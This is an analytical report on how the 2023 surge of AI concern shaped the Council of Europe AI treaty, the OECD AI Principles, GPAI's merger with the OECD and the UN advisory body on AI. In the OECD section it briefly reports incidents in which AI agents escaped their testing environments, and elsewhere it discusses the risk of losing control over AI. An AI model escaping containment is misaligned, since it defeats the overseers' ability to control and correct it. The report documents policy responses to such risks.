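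Critics have mostly blamed the United States. Stoyanova reports the view that the involvement of states such as the US diluted the treaty's safeguards. Statewatch wrote during the negotiations that civil society organisations had been shut out "at the behest of the USA". The Council of Europe, however, says 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Both accounts could be true if these observers attended the plenary meetings but not the closed drafting sessions. The complaints about safeguards and access don't identify which governments wanted to drop the direct coverage of private companies.

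How the treaty would treat private companies was undecided before the surge. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, ICC Sweden told its members that the treaty covered the private sector "at this stage". It thought individual states were highly likely to decide on the exact mechanisms, which was a fairly good forecast of the outcome.

The direction of the change also makes the surge an unlikely cause. The alarm about AI in 2023 was largely about what private companies were building, so it should have made governments keener for the treaty to cover those companies. But ChatGPT also made AI companies look more valuable, which may have made some governments more protective of them.

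The governments' negotiating positions could settle this, but they are confidential. When Stoyanova asked for them in 2025, CAI's secretariat replied that the preparatory works were "not publicly accessible". This is normal at the Council of Europe, whose ministers in 1965 rejected a proposal to publish such papers. CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, complained in February 2023 that people had leaked documents and delegations' positions.

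One leaked document, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), does contain the views of some governments, including Andorra, Azerbaijan and Malta. It dates from 8 September 2022, so it shows only what those governments wanted before the surge. To find out whether the surge changed their minds, outsiders would need a similar document from mid-2023.

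### Generative AI, frontier AI and catastrophe

The treaty and its official commentary contain neither "generative AI" nor "frontier AI", and they do not discuss human extinction or a loss of control over advanced systems. The commentary is mainly about discrimination, privacy, threats to democracy and repression by governments. The Council of Europe did not avoid the newer terms on principle, since one of its later texts describes "a significant surge in the development of Generative AI".

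The negotiators did pay more attention to AI-generated content as the talks went on. The zero draft's definition of AI listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The revised draft of January 2023 added the generation of text, sound and images to a list of 13 functions. That was five weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the chair may have had in mind image generators, which had already attracted attention in 2022. In July the production of "text, sound, image or other content" came first in the definition. The final treaty includes content among AI's outputs because it follows the OECD's wording.

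The clearest sign of the product shock is a provision on identifying AI-generated content. It first appeared in the December 2023 draft, in the square brackets negotiators use for wording they have not agreed on. That draft linked it to the article on protecting democracy, while the final treaty includes it under transparency. In the commentary, the Council of Europe suggests labels and watermarks as possible methods, and notes that worries about AI in elections "have intensified with recent technological advancements".

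A duty to identify AI-generated content would make little sense as a response to warnings about extinction, so if the surge produced this provision, it did so through the product shock. The EU AI Act is another possible source, since the European Commission had proposed mandatory disclosure of deepfakes in 2021 and EU negotiators could have brought the idea with them.

The catastrophic-risk warnings had little visible influence on the treaty or its commentary. One passage in the commentary seems to reflect them, but its language is almost identical to that of the Commission's proposal of April 2021, nearly two years before the pause letter. The passage recommends that, where appropriate, AI systems used in decisions about human rights should have limits "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

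The commentary also cites the surge's best-known diplomatic products, listing the G7's Hiroshima principles and code among the texts that negotiators took into account and the Bletchley Declaration among those that inspired them. Governments published all of these after the seventh of CAI's ten negotiating meetings, so the texts had little time to influence the treaty much. The commentary explains in some detail why the negotiators chose the OECD's definition, but it does not connect any article of the treaty to Hiroshima or Bletchley. Many of the negotiating governments had just endorsed the G7 and Bletchley texts and may have included them partly out of courtesy.

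### More countries at the table

The surge more plausibly affected who took part. In September 2022 the observer states were Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later, bringing the total to eleven. Public attention to AI could easily have persuaded these five distant governments that the negotiations in Strasbourg were worth joining.

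However, the Council of Europe had sought participants from outside Europe all along. CAHAI had recommended a treaty that non-European states could easily join, and ICC Sweden compared the plan to the Budapest Convention, the Council's treaty on cybercrime, which is open to countries around the world. The newcomers have also shown limited interest so far. Of the five, only Uruguay had signed by October 2026, compared with four of the original six.

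The 21 signatories are the EU, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five countries from other regions. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, ten signed on the opening day in September 2024, one more later that year, seven in 2025 and three in 2026. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, as an AI summit in Paris was ending. That summit was part of the series that began at Bletchley, so the surge may have helped the treaty indirectly by giving countries an occasion to sign it.

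The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), but no individual state had ratified it by October 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act, which it had adopted two years earlier.

The treaty has one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Three of the five must come from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member. The zero draft required six ratifications, including four from members. After the fifth ratification, the treaty will take effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. A fifth ratification in December 2026, for example, would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

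Some commercial websites report that the treaty is already in force or soon will be. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), updated in August 2025, gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date and names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified the treaty. But the United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France was covered only by the EU's signature.

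## Revised: the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD AI Principles were three and a half years old when ChatGPT appeared, so the surge could only have affected what governments did with them afterwards. OECD governments amended the Principles in November 2023 and again in May 2024. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which was based on the same Principles.

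### The Principles before the surge

The expert group behind the Principles had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. According to the OECD, they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital policy committee turned their conclusions into a draft and approved it in March. Ministers adopted the Principles on 22 May 2019.

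A month later the G20, a group of major economies, agreed on non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This extended the reach of the OECD's principles to China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) already considered the OECD's text the most prominent set of international guidelines on AI ethics.

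Five of the ten principles concern how people should develop and use AI. They cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding, training for workers and international cooperation.

Under the 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work properly and "not pose unreasonable safety risk", both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and developers and operators should keep records of their data and decisions and manage risks at every stage of a system's life. These are ordinary product-safety demands that would suit a medical scanner or a self-driving car. The principle did not mention overriding a system or shutting it down.

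In 2019, governments also told the digital policy committee to report on how countries were carrying out the Recommendation "no later than five years following its adoption", which meant by 22 May 2024. A review in early 2024 was therefore already predictable in 2019.

### A new definition, six months early

The amendment of 8 November 2023 changed only the definition of an AI system, but the change mattered because legislators copy the OECD's definition into binding law.

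| Element | 2019 | November 2023 | Main purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | Technical accuracy |
| Input | Not mentioned | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | Technical accuracy |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Coverage of generative AI |
| Surroundings that outputs influence | "Real or virtual" | "Physical or virtual" | Clarity and alignment with other international texts |
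| Behaviour after release | Varying autonomy | Varying autonomy and "adaptiveness" | Technical accuracy |

The 2019 definition assumed that people specify what a system is for. That fits a program that prices insurance, but a chatbot learns much of its behaviour from training data without anyone stating it as a goal. The changes on input and adaptiveness are also technical corrections, and all three changes would have been just as justified in 2021.

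Only the word "content" points directly to generative AI. But the European Commission had already listed content among the outputs of AI systems in its April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The Commission therefore included it without prompting from the surge of concern, and the OECD would probably have done the same in time.

The five-year deadline doesn't explain why the OECD acted in November 2023, since the committee could have waited another six months and made all the changes together. The OECD's explanation that "a window of opportunity was identified" that year doesn't specify what the opportunity was.

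The AI Act most likely explains the timing. EU legislators were settling its final text that autumn and reached a political agreement in early December, a month after the OECD amended its definition. The Act's definition closely follows the new one, as does the Council of Europe treaty's. If the OECD had waited until May 2024, its definition would have come too late for either text. The surge probably helped governments agree on the word "content", but the date fits the EU's timetable better than it fits ChatGPT's release almost a year earlier.

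### The five-year report

The OECD (2024) completed its five-year report on 24 April, and ministers approved the second amendment to the Recommendation on 3 May, less than three weeks before the deadline.

The 2019 instruction required a report, though, and not an amendment. The committee judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" and could have stopped there. Instead it proposed changes to most of the principles, usually with a reason for each. These are the ones that matter most for judging the influence of the surge:

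| Subject | 2019 | May 2024 | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Not mentioned | Developers and operators should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI | Generative AI |
| Misuse | Safety under foreseeable misuse | Also human oversight to address intentional and unintentional misuse | Generative AI |
| Privacy | In the text | Also in the principle's heading | Generative AI and alignment with the AI Act and others |
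| Intellectual property | Not mentioned | Listed among the risks to manage | Generative AI |
| Losing control of a system | Not mentioned | Means to override, repair or decommission harmful systems | Bletchley summit |
| Cooperation on rules | Interoperable technical standards | Also laws and policies that work together across borders | Growth in national and regional AI rules |
| Environment | "Protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Scheduled review |

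The committee cited generative AI more often than any other cause. It wrote that worries about intellectual property had "increased dramatically with the rise of generative AI", and it connected the new wording on disinformation to increasingly realistic synthetic content. These are product-shock concerns, which people develop after seeing what a chatbot or image generator can do.

The influence of the AI Act is harder to isolate. The committee cited the Act as one reason to put privacy in a heading, but it also cited an American risk-management framework and the priorities of OECD and G7 members. It justified the wording on compatible rules by the number of AI policies that governments around the world were adopting, of which the Act was the most important.

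The EU was also moving closer to the OECD. On 19 April 2024 the European Commission told EU governments that it intended to declare the EU's adherence to the revised Recommendation, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The OECD announced in *Evolving with innovation* that the EU had become one of 47 adherents. The EU would have had little reason to join if the new text had conflicted with the AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted in March 2024.

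Several other changes had nothing to do with the surge and were edits that a committee would make after five years anyway. The committee moved the passages on record-keeping and risk management from safety to accountability, because they apply to all the principles. It also simplified the description of an AI system's life cycle to match one that the OECD had used since 2022.

Two changes arguably weakened the text. Developers and operators now have to address only "harmful" bias, whereas the 2019 version referred simply to bias. The new version offers plain explanations to everyone affected by a system, not just those who want to challenge its output, but only "where feasible and useful". Large language models are much harder to explain than the scoring systems that were common in 2019, which may be why governments wanted the qualification.

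### A trace of the catastrophic-risk warnings

The provision on overriding and decommissioning systems is the best evidence that the warnings about catastrophic risk influenced the Principles. The committee proposed it "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", and named the Bletchley summit as a place where governments had held those discussions. This is fairly strong evidence, because officials drafting a technical report for ministers have less reason to embellish their motives than a prime minister making a speech. They did have some reason to show that a 2019 text was still current after the summits.

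However, the Commission had already proposed in 2021 that people overseeing high-risk systems should be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The OECD's version recommends mechanisms only "as appropriate", and it covers any system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", which could mean faulty recruitment software as easily as a highly capable model. The Recommendation's principles do not contain the terms "generative AI" or "frontier AI".

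In an OECD questionnaire in December 2023, most governments that answered the question about risks chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI. This is weak evidence of what governments were worried about, because only seven answered that question, compared with seventeen for the one on opportunities, and they had to choose from a list. In other answers, some governments asked whether the Principles were adequate for frontier models, and one wanted more work on testing such models.

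Without the surge, ministers would still have received a report in spring 2024 and would probably have approved some amendments. The environmental wording and the rearranged passages would have been easy to agree on. I expect the passage on disinformation would have been weaker or absent, and there would probably have been no provision on override, since the committee gave a discussion at Bletchley as its reason for that provision.

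### The surge at the OECD's offices

The surge had more effect on the OECD's daily work than on its Principles. In April 2023 the OECD published an analysis of language models and set up an expert group to study the spread and effects of generative AI. In September it began publishing a series of papers on the same subject. It also surveyed G7 governments for the Hiroshima process. Traffic to its AI policy website rose by 350 per cent in a year, to more than 50,000 monthly users by mid-2023.

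The OECD could respond quickly because it already had the staff and committees. It had created a permanent working party on AI governance in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and its network of outside experts dated from 2020. The surge in concern gave these people a new subject to work on, and governments did not have to create any new bodies.

### A climate panel for AI

The Global Partnership on AI might have seemed better placed to benefit from the concern about AI risk, because Canada and France had modelled their 2018 proposal for it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess research for governments. A body that did the same for AI would have been very useful in 2023.

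The United States objected to the plan and was the only G7 member that did not support the panel at the 2019 summit in Biarritz, according to Brookings' commentary *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). It joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the "International Panel on AI" became the "Global Partnership on AI".

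Expectations for the Partnership were still high when it launched in June 2020. A few weeks earlier, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) had argued for a global AI agency in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*. They listed the Partnership among the initiatives that might take on that role, which would have spared governments from creating a new organisation.

Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw most of the Partnership's work. Experts met in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, while a small secretariat at the OECD supported the member governments. Membership almost doubled in four years, from 15 to 29, and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings considers this expansion the Partnership's clearest success.

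Brookings identifies three weaknesses, all of which date from the Partnership's early design:

- Canada and France controlled the centres, so other members felt little ownership of the work.
- Governments find it very hard to give money to another government's research centre, and the founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary. The resulting shortage of reliable money led to frequent staff turnover.
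- Many experts believed that they would be recommending policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that elsewhere, and that the Partnership should produce practical tools.

The confusion over the Partnership's purpose frustrated the experts and left it with few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network produced definitions, a system for classifying AI and a project to track AI incidents. Brookings published this account after the merger, which it strongly approved of, so the account may make the outcome look more inevitable than it was. But the Partnership's own documents confirm that it was struggling.

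### The hosting agreement runs out

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement but failed, according to the secretariat's concept note on the merger (GPAI, 2024). They extended the old agreement by six months to allow time to find a lasting arrangement.

Even then, a merger was not the obvious outcome, because ministers meeting in New Delhi in December 2023 had declared their dedication to the Partnership's "unique and independent identity". A working group met five times between January and May 2024 and offered two options. The Partnership could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD but keep its name. The Partnership's executive council chose the second option in March, and ministers announced the merger in New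 Delhi on 3 July 2024.

The surge did give the Partnership some work. In May 2023, G7 leaders asked for the Hiroshima process to cooperate with both the OECD and the Partnership. In the declaration they issued with the merger, GPAI ministers paid particular attention to the risks of advanced AI (GPAI, 2024). But the OECD, not the Partnership, surveyed the G7 governments on generative AI. The Partnership was looking for a new home and a stable budget when demand for its expertise was highest.

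There is better evidence that the surge displaced the Partnership. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a "State of the Science" report on AI, which is close to what Canada and France had wanted their panel to produce. The United Kingdom, which hosted the meeting, was a founding member of the Partnership. A week earlier, the UN Secretary-General had appointed his own expert body. If governments had seen the Partnership as the natural source of scientific advice on AI, they could have asked it to do this work.

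But they had decided against giving it that role long before 2023. The new bodies took over more of the 2018 proposal's ambitions than of the Partnership's actual work. They may have made it harder to argue for keeping the Partnership independent, but no member is known to have given this as a reason for the merger. The Partnership justified the merger by citing lower costs, less duplication and wider participation.

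The surge therefore mostly coincided with troubles the Partnership already had. The hosting agreement would have expired in December 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and the disputes over money and control would still have made it hard to renew. The surge may have affected how members resolved the problem, since the OECD had become a more attractive partner during 2023.

The surge of concern changed the OECD's agenda because the OECD had a budget, a clear mandate and a text that governments could amend. The Partnership had none of these and did not benefit in the same way. Politicians who wanted to be seen to act on AI could also get more attention by starting something new than by repairing the Partnership.

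### Both in 2026

Under the merger, the Partnership kept its name but now works under OECD rules and with OECD staff. All members have an equal say, including countries such as India and Brazil that do not belong to the OECD. Member representatives meet at least twice a year and decide by consensus, while ministers set the general direction. The two expert networks have combined, and the centres in Montreal and Paris, along with a newer one in Tokyo, can propose projects but no longer run the programme.

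Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing membership to 46 countries. According to the co-chairs' summary from GPAI (2026), the priorities of ministers who met in New Delhi that month included data on computing capacity, a policy toolkit for countries around the world, and AI in agriculture. They also wanted more companies to join the G7's reporting framework, which the OECD runs.

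The agenda has moved on from chatbots to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, is based on interviews with organisations in several regions about how they use and govern them. In December the OECD's AI policy website published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* in response to recent incidents in which agents escaped from their testing environments.

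The Principles have not changed since May 2024. The digital policy committee must report on them again by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that.

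## Revived: the UN Secretary-General's advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a UN body on AI in June 2020, four days before the Global Partnership on AI launched. The idea therefore predates the 2023 surge of concern, but the surge may explain why the UN acted on it that October and why the resulting body differed from the one Guterres had described.

### The plan of 2020

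The proposal grew out of a wider UN effort on digital technology. In July 2018 Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a 20-member group co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The panel reported in June 2019, and the UN held eight round tables on its recommendations. Guterres then set out his own plans in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020).

The Roadmap was mostly about internet access, digital skills and human rights. In its short passages on AI, Guterres described three gaps. Developing countries were largely absent from the main international discussions. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, with no common platform to bring them together. Public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee AI or use it well.

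Guterres proposed a "multi-stakeholder advisory body" to address these problems of inclusion, coordination and capacity. Its members would be states, UN entities, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. They would advise him and the wider world, share good practice and exchange views on technical standards. He promised to appoint a technology envoy in 2021 but gave no date for the AI body.

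Guterres named autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the misuse of facial recognition as dangers of AI, but not human extinction. Several organisations that worried about extinction were already involved, however. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, was one of six leaders of the round table on AI. OpenAI, DeepMind and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, also took part. Their access to the UN in 2020 was not enough to get the advisory body created.

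### Three years of delay

UN officials do not appear to have explained the delay publicly. The most visible obstacle was the lack of a technology envoy. In January 2021 Guterres gave the post to Fabrizio Hochschild, the adviser who had coordinated the follow-up to the 2019 report. Within days the UN placed him on leave while it investigated complaints against him. The case was still unresolved that autumn, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be* (2021). In December Hochschild appealed against a decision not to renew his contract. Guterres dismissed him after a year-long investigation, as Lederer reported in *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*. The UN did not disclose its reasons.

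Maria-Francesca Spatolisano ran the office as acting envoy in the meantime. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022) announced a permanent successor that June, and Gill started work on 18 July, according to Swissinfo. By then, the UN had gone almost 18 months without a permanent envoy at work.

The vacancy cannot be the whole explanation, because other parts of the Roadmap moved ahead during it. The United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), an April progress report, describes a project that had already mapped over 800,000 schools to connect them to the internet. On the AI body, it reports only that consultations were continuing. Spatolisano was still calling the body a proposal in December, in the United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation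 and Governance Forum 2021* (2021). It still did not exist nine months after Gill arrived as permanent envoy.

The original design may have been an obstacle too. A body with states as members would have forced Guterres to decide which of 193 governments got a seat. He also had less reason to hurry while other organisations were doing similar work. The Global Partnership had just started, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was preparing a recommendation on AI ethics that governments agreed in 2021. These explanations are plausible but undocumented.

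There is no sign that Guterres dropped the idea. An undated entry by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the envoy's office as "coordinating the implementation" of the proposal. But nobody had carried it out before 2023, so the body still counts as revived.

### A change of plan in seven weeks

The best evidence that the surge affected the timing comes from comparing two of Guterres's plans. The first is in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy brief 5* (2023), dated 25 April, about a month after the pause letter. In it, Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments could adopt at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders due in September 2024. He recommended that member states establish an AI advisory body within the compact's framework, with members from much the same groups as in the 2020 plan.

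Guterres was clearly paying attention to the surge by then. He complained that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He also asked governments to consider another UN board's idea of a fund for research on existential risks from AI. But he had not yet moved up the advisory body's creation. If governments had created it through the compact, it could hardly have started work before the end of September 2024.

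On 12 June 2023 Guterres announced that he would create the body himself that autumn. It would start about a year earlier than planned and no longer depended on an agreement among governments.

Neither the envoy nor the Summit explains this change, because Gill had been in office since the previous July and the Summit's date had not moved. In the intervening seven weeks, the G7 had launched its Hiroshima process, AI scientists and executives had issued their statement on extinction, and the British government had announced an AI summit. OpenAI's chief executive had also recently met Guterres and his senior managers. All of these events were part of the surge or closely connected with it.

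This inference is uncertain because UN documents take time to write and approve. Guterres may already have been considering a faster route when the April brief came out. If so, the plan changed more gradually than the two dates suggest, though probably still during the surge.

### The briefing of 12 June

Guterres's press briefing that day, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, was mainly about lies and hatred on social media, but he opened with AI. He said the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and loudest from its developers, who had declared it a threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He wanted people to take these warnings seriously.

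But he immediately added that generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing, meaning disinformation and hate speech that fuelled conflict and threatened democracy. The rest of his prepared remarks dealt with those problems and a voluntary code of conduct to address them.

Guterres raised the advisory body in answer to a question, not in his prepared remarks. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press had mentioned the extinction statement and asked whether the UN should use the gathering of world leaders in September to start a discussion of AI. Guterres replied that a member state had already announced an AI summit and that the UN would support it rather than compete with it. Because a summit needed serious preparation, he said, he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create the AI body right after a September summit on the Sustainable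 Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. He did not mention in his answer that he had proposed such a body three years earlier.

Guterres announced the body in reply to a question about the warnings of extinction. The change of plan since April is stronger evidence that the warnings caused the body than this reply is, because he would probably have answered in much the same way if the body had been in preparation for other reasons and he had simply used the question to mention it.

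Other parts of the briefing suggest that the warnings did affect his thinking. He said he would look favourably on an international AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that monitors nuclear programmes, though he stressed that only member states could create one. Such an agency makes more sense as a response to a technology that might cause a catastrophe than to fake images or copyright disputes. Asked for his own assessment of AI, he said the central question was whether humans would keep control, and he warned of creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

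Britain's announcement of a summit, five days before the briefing, may also have influenced the form of the UN's response. A second summit that year would have looked like competition with Britain, whereas Guterres could set up an expert body alone.

### From the Security Council to the launch

The United Kingdom, which held the UN Security Council's presidency that month, convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the meeting as part of a broader British campaign to draw attention to AI. The meeting is therefore evidence of the British government's interest at least as much as of the UN's.

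Two outside experts briefed the Council, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should not leave AI development to companies alone and needed reliable ways to test AI systems. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. Most of the governments that spoke were more concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, though Mozambique's minister referred to possible "catastrophic outcomes" and called for an intergovernmental agreement to monitor AI.

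In his speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*, Guterres said generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him and noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. He also cited warnings from generative AI's creators of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and described the advisory body as a first step. The body would now have to report on the options for global governance by the end of the year.

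Guterres's tone was different when he launched the body on 26 October. In his remarks, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he talked about chatbots, voice cloning and an app that had shown him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak. The harms he listed were disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud. "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", he said, it was already clear that malicious uses of AI could threaten democracy. He devoted much of the speech to what AI could do for developing countries.

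The launch came six days before the Bletchley summit, and Guterres may have wanted to give the UN a distinct role. Many UN members had more immediate reason to worry about being left out of AI's benefits than about losing control of the most advanced models. But Guterres's views may not have changed much. He had already warned in June that worry about future catastrophes should not distract from present harms, and a press launch suited optimism better than a debate on international security did.

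### The plans and the body compared

By the time of the launch, Guterres had described an AI advisory body in three different ways.

| | Plan of June 2020 | Plan of April 2023 | Body of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Secretary-General | Member states, through the Global Digital Compact | Secretary-General |
| Main purpose | Inclusion, coordination and capacity-building | Reviewing AI rules and helping to align them | Analysing AI and recommending how to govern it internationally |
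| Members | States, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups | Experts and representatives from much the same groups | 39 individuals serving in a personal capacity |
| Duration | Not specified | Regular meetings with no end date | One year, with a possible extension |
| Deadline for reports | None | None | December 2023 and summer 2024 |

The body's purpose changed less than its form. Guterres still wanted to include developing countries and connect the many existing initiatives. The United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a call for nominations that closed on 31 August 2023, explicitly traced the body to the 2020 Roadmap and reused some of the Roadmap's wording.

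The emphasis on institutions was new. The 2020 body would mainly have helped existing organisations work together, whereas the 2023 body had to advise on which institutions governments should build next. Guterres had moved some way towards this in April, when he suggested that the body could offer options for "internationally agreed measures". The surge is a likely cause of the change, because it had led politicians and company executives to seriously discuss a global AI agency.

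The change in membership had a precedent in the 2018 panel on digital cooperation, whose members also served in a personal capacity. UN officials wrote that they had drawn lessons from that panel when they designed the new body. This form need not have come from the surge, but the surge gave Guterres a good reason to choose it, since appointing individuals is much faster than negotiating seats for governments.

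The surge probably also increased interest in joining the body. More than 1,800 people from 128 countries were nominated, according to a presentation on *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's main report. The United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* includes an early description of the body with up to 32 members, but Guterres appointed 39. There is no 2020 count of nominations for comparison, but it is hard to imagine so many for an unpaid UN committee on AI in a quiet year.

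*Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a UN funding document from November, gives some support to a rival explanation, that the Summit of the Future prompted the revival. It describes the compact and the Summit as a "unique policy window". Officials also wanted to bring together the initiatives of the G7, the EU and others, and thought it "very likely" that developments in AI or its governance would outpace a global approach, which suggests they were worried about being overtaken. They requested only 357,581 dollars, about 70 per cent of it for travel, so this was not a large UN investment in response to the alarm.

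Of the five questions about an initiative, timing is therefore the one that the surge explains most clearly. The surge may also help explain the body's form, its task of proposing institutions and the large number of candidates. Whether the body would have existed without the surge depends on how long the proposal would otherwise have waited.

### How much longer might it have waited?

A simple rule gives a rough estimate. If a proposal has waited n months and nothing else is known about it, the chance of a launch within the next t months is:

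chance = t ÷ (n + t)

This is because someone who looks at the proposal at a random moment between proposal and launch is equally likely to find any fraction of the wait already over. If the launch comes within t more months, the whole wait is at most n + t months, so the fraction already over is at least n ÷ (n + t). The chance of that is 1 − n ÷ (n + t), or t ÷ (n + t).

When Guterres made his announcement in June 2023, the proposal had been pending for 36 months, and the launch came 4.5 months later. Under the rule, the chance of a launch within those 4.5 months was 4.5 ÷ 40.5, or about 11 per cent, and the chance of a launch within another 36 months was 50 per cent.

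The rule depends on three assumptions, none of which quite holds here. The first is that the moment of looking is random, but June 2023 stands out because Guterres made his announcement then. The second is that the launch will eventually happen, which makes the rule too optimistic for proposals that organisations quietly abandon. The third is that nothing else is known about the proposal, but quite a lot is.

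To estimate the effect of the surge, the calculation should also start at the end of November 2022 rather than in June 2023, because by June the surge had been under way for six months. At the end of November 2022, the proposal had waited about 29.5 months and the launch was 11 months away. Starting there raises the estimate to 27 per cent.

Gill's appointment should raise it further. If the vacancy had held up the proposal, the 17.5 months without a permanent envoy are weak evidence of how long the proposal would take once someone was in charge. The table shows the effect of leaving those months out.

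| Starting point | Months waited | Months until the launch | Chance of a launch by 26 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 36 | 4.5 | 11% |
| June 2023, without the vacancy | 18.5 | 4.5 | 20% |
| November 2022 | 29.5 | 11 | 27% |
| November 2022, without the vacancy | 12 | 11 | 48% |

The 48 per cent figure is probably too high because it is based on the assumption that the vacancy was the only obstacle, yet other parts of the Roadmap progressed without a permanent envoy. A figure between 27 and 48 per cent is more reasonable.

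The Summit of the Future should also raise the estimate. The General Assembly had arranged the summit before the surge, and it gave Guterres a date by which expert advice on AI would be useful. The actual body finished its final report about eleven months after its first meeting, so anyone who wanted such a report by the summit in September 2024 would have had to start in late 2023.

The April brief, however, shows that five months into the surge Guterres was still planning for governments to create the body through the compact, which meant after the Summit. Without the surge, he would have had even less reason to hurry. Overall, the chance that he would still have launched it by October 2023 seems to be about one in three.

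The chance of a launch by the end of 2024 would have been much higher. Counting from November 2022, the simple rule gives 46 per cent, or 68 per cent without the vacancy. The compact would have given governments an obvious opportunity to create the body, so three in four is a reasonable guess. On these figures, without the surge the body would more likely have launched about a year later than never have launched at all.

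### What the body led to

The body first met on 27 October 2023, the day after its launch, and published an interim report on 21 December. According to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the report proposed seven functions for international AI governance, including scanning for future risks and helping countries share data, computing capacity and talent. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* linked the speed of this work to several months of global competition for leadership in AI regulation, and described the report as partly an attempt to claim a role for the UN.

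The final report followed in September 2024. The UN AI Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. This was the problem of inclusion that Guterres had identified in 2020, now with numbers attached. The members made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue among governments and others
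- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to help countries develop AI skills
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for AI training data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The advisory body discussed an international AI agency, which Guterres had suggested in June 2023, but did not include one among its seven recommendations. Its immediate plans therefore left out the idea that best fitted the warnings about catastrophe. Most of the recommendations would have suited the concerns of 2020 as well as those of 2023.

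The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted on 22 September 2024, included the panel and the dialogue. If governments had created the advisory body through the compact, as Guterres proposed in April 2023, its members could not have contributed recommendations to the negotiations. Setting up the body a year later might therefore have delayed the panel and the dialogue by much longer than a year. But Canada and France had proposed a scientific panel on AI in 2018, so governments could have put one in the compact without the body's advice.

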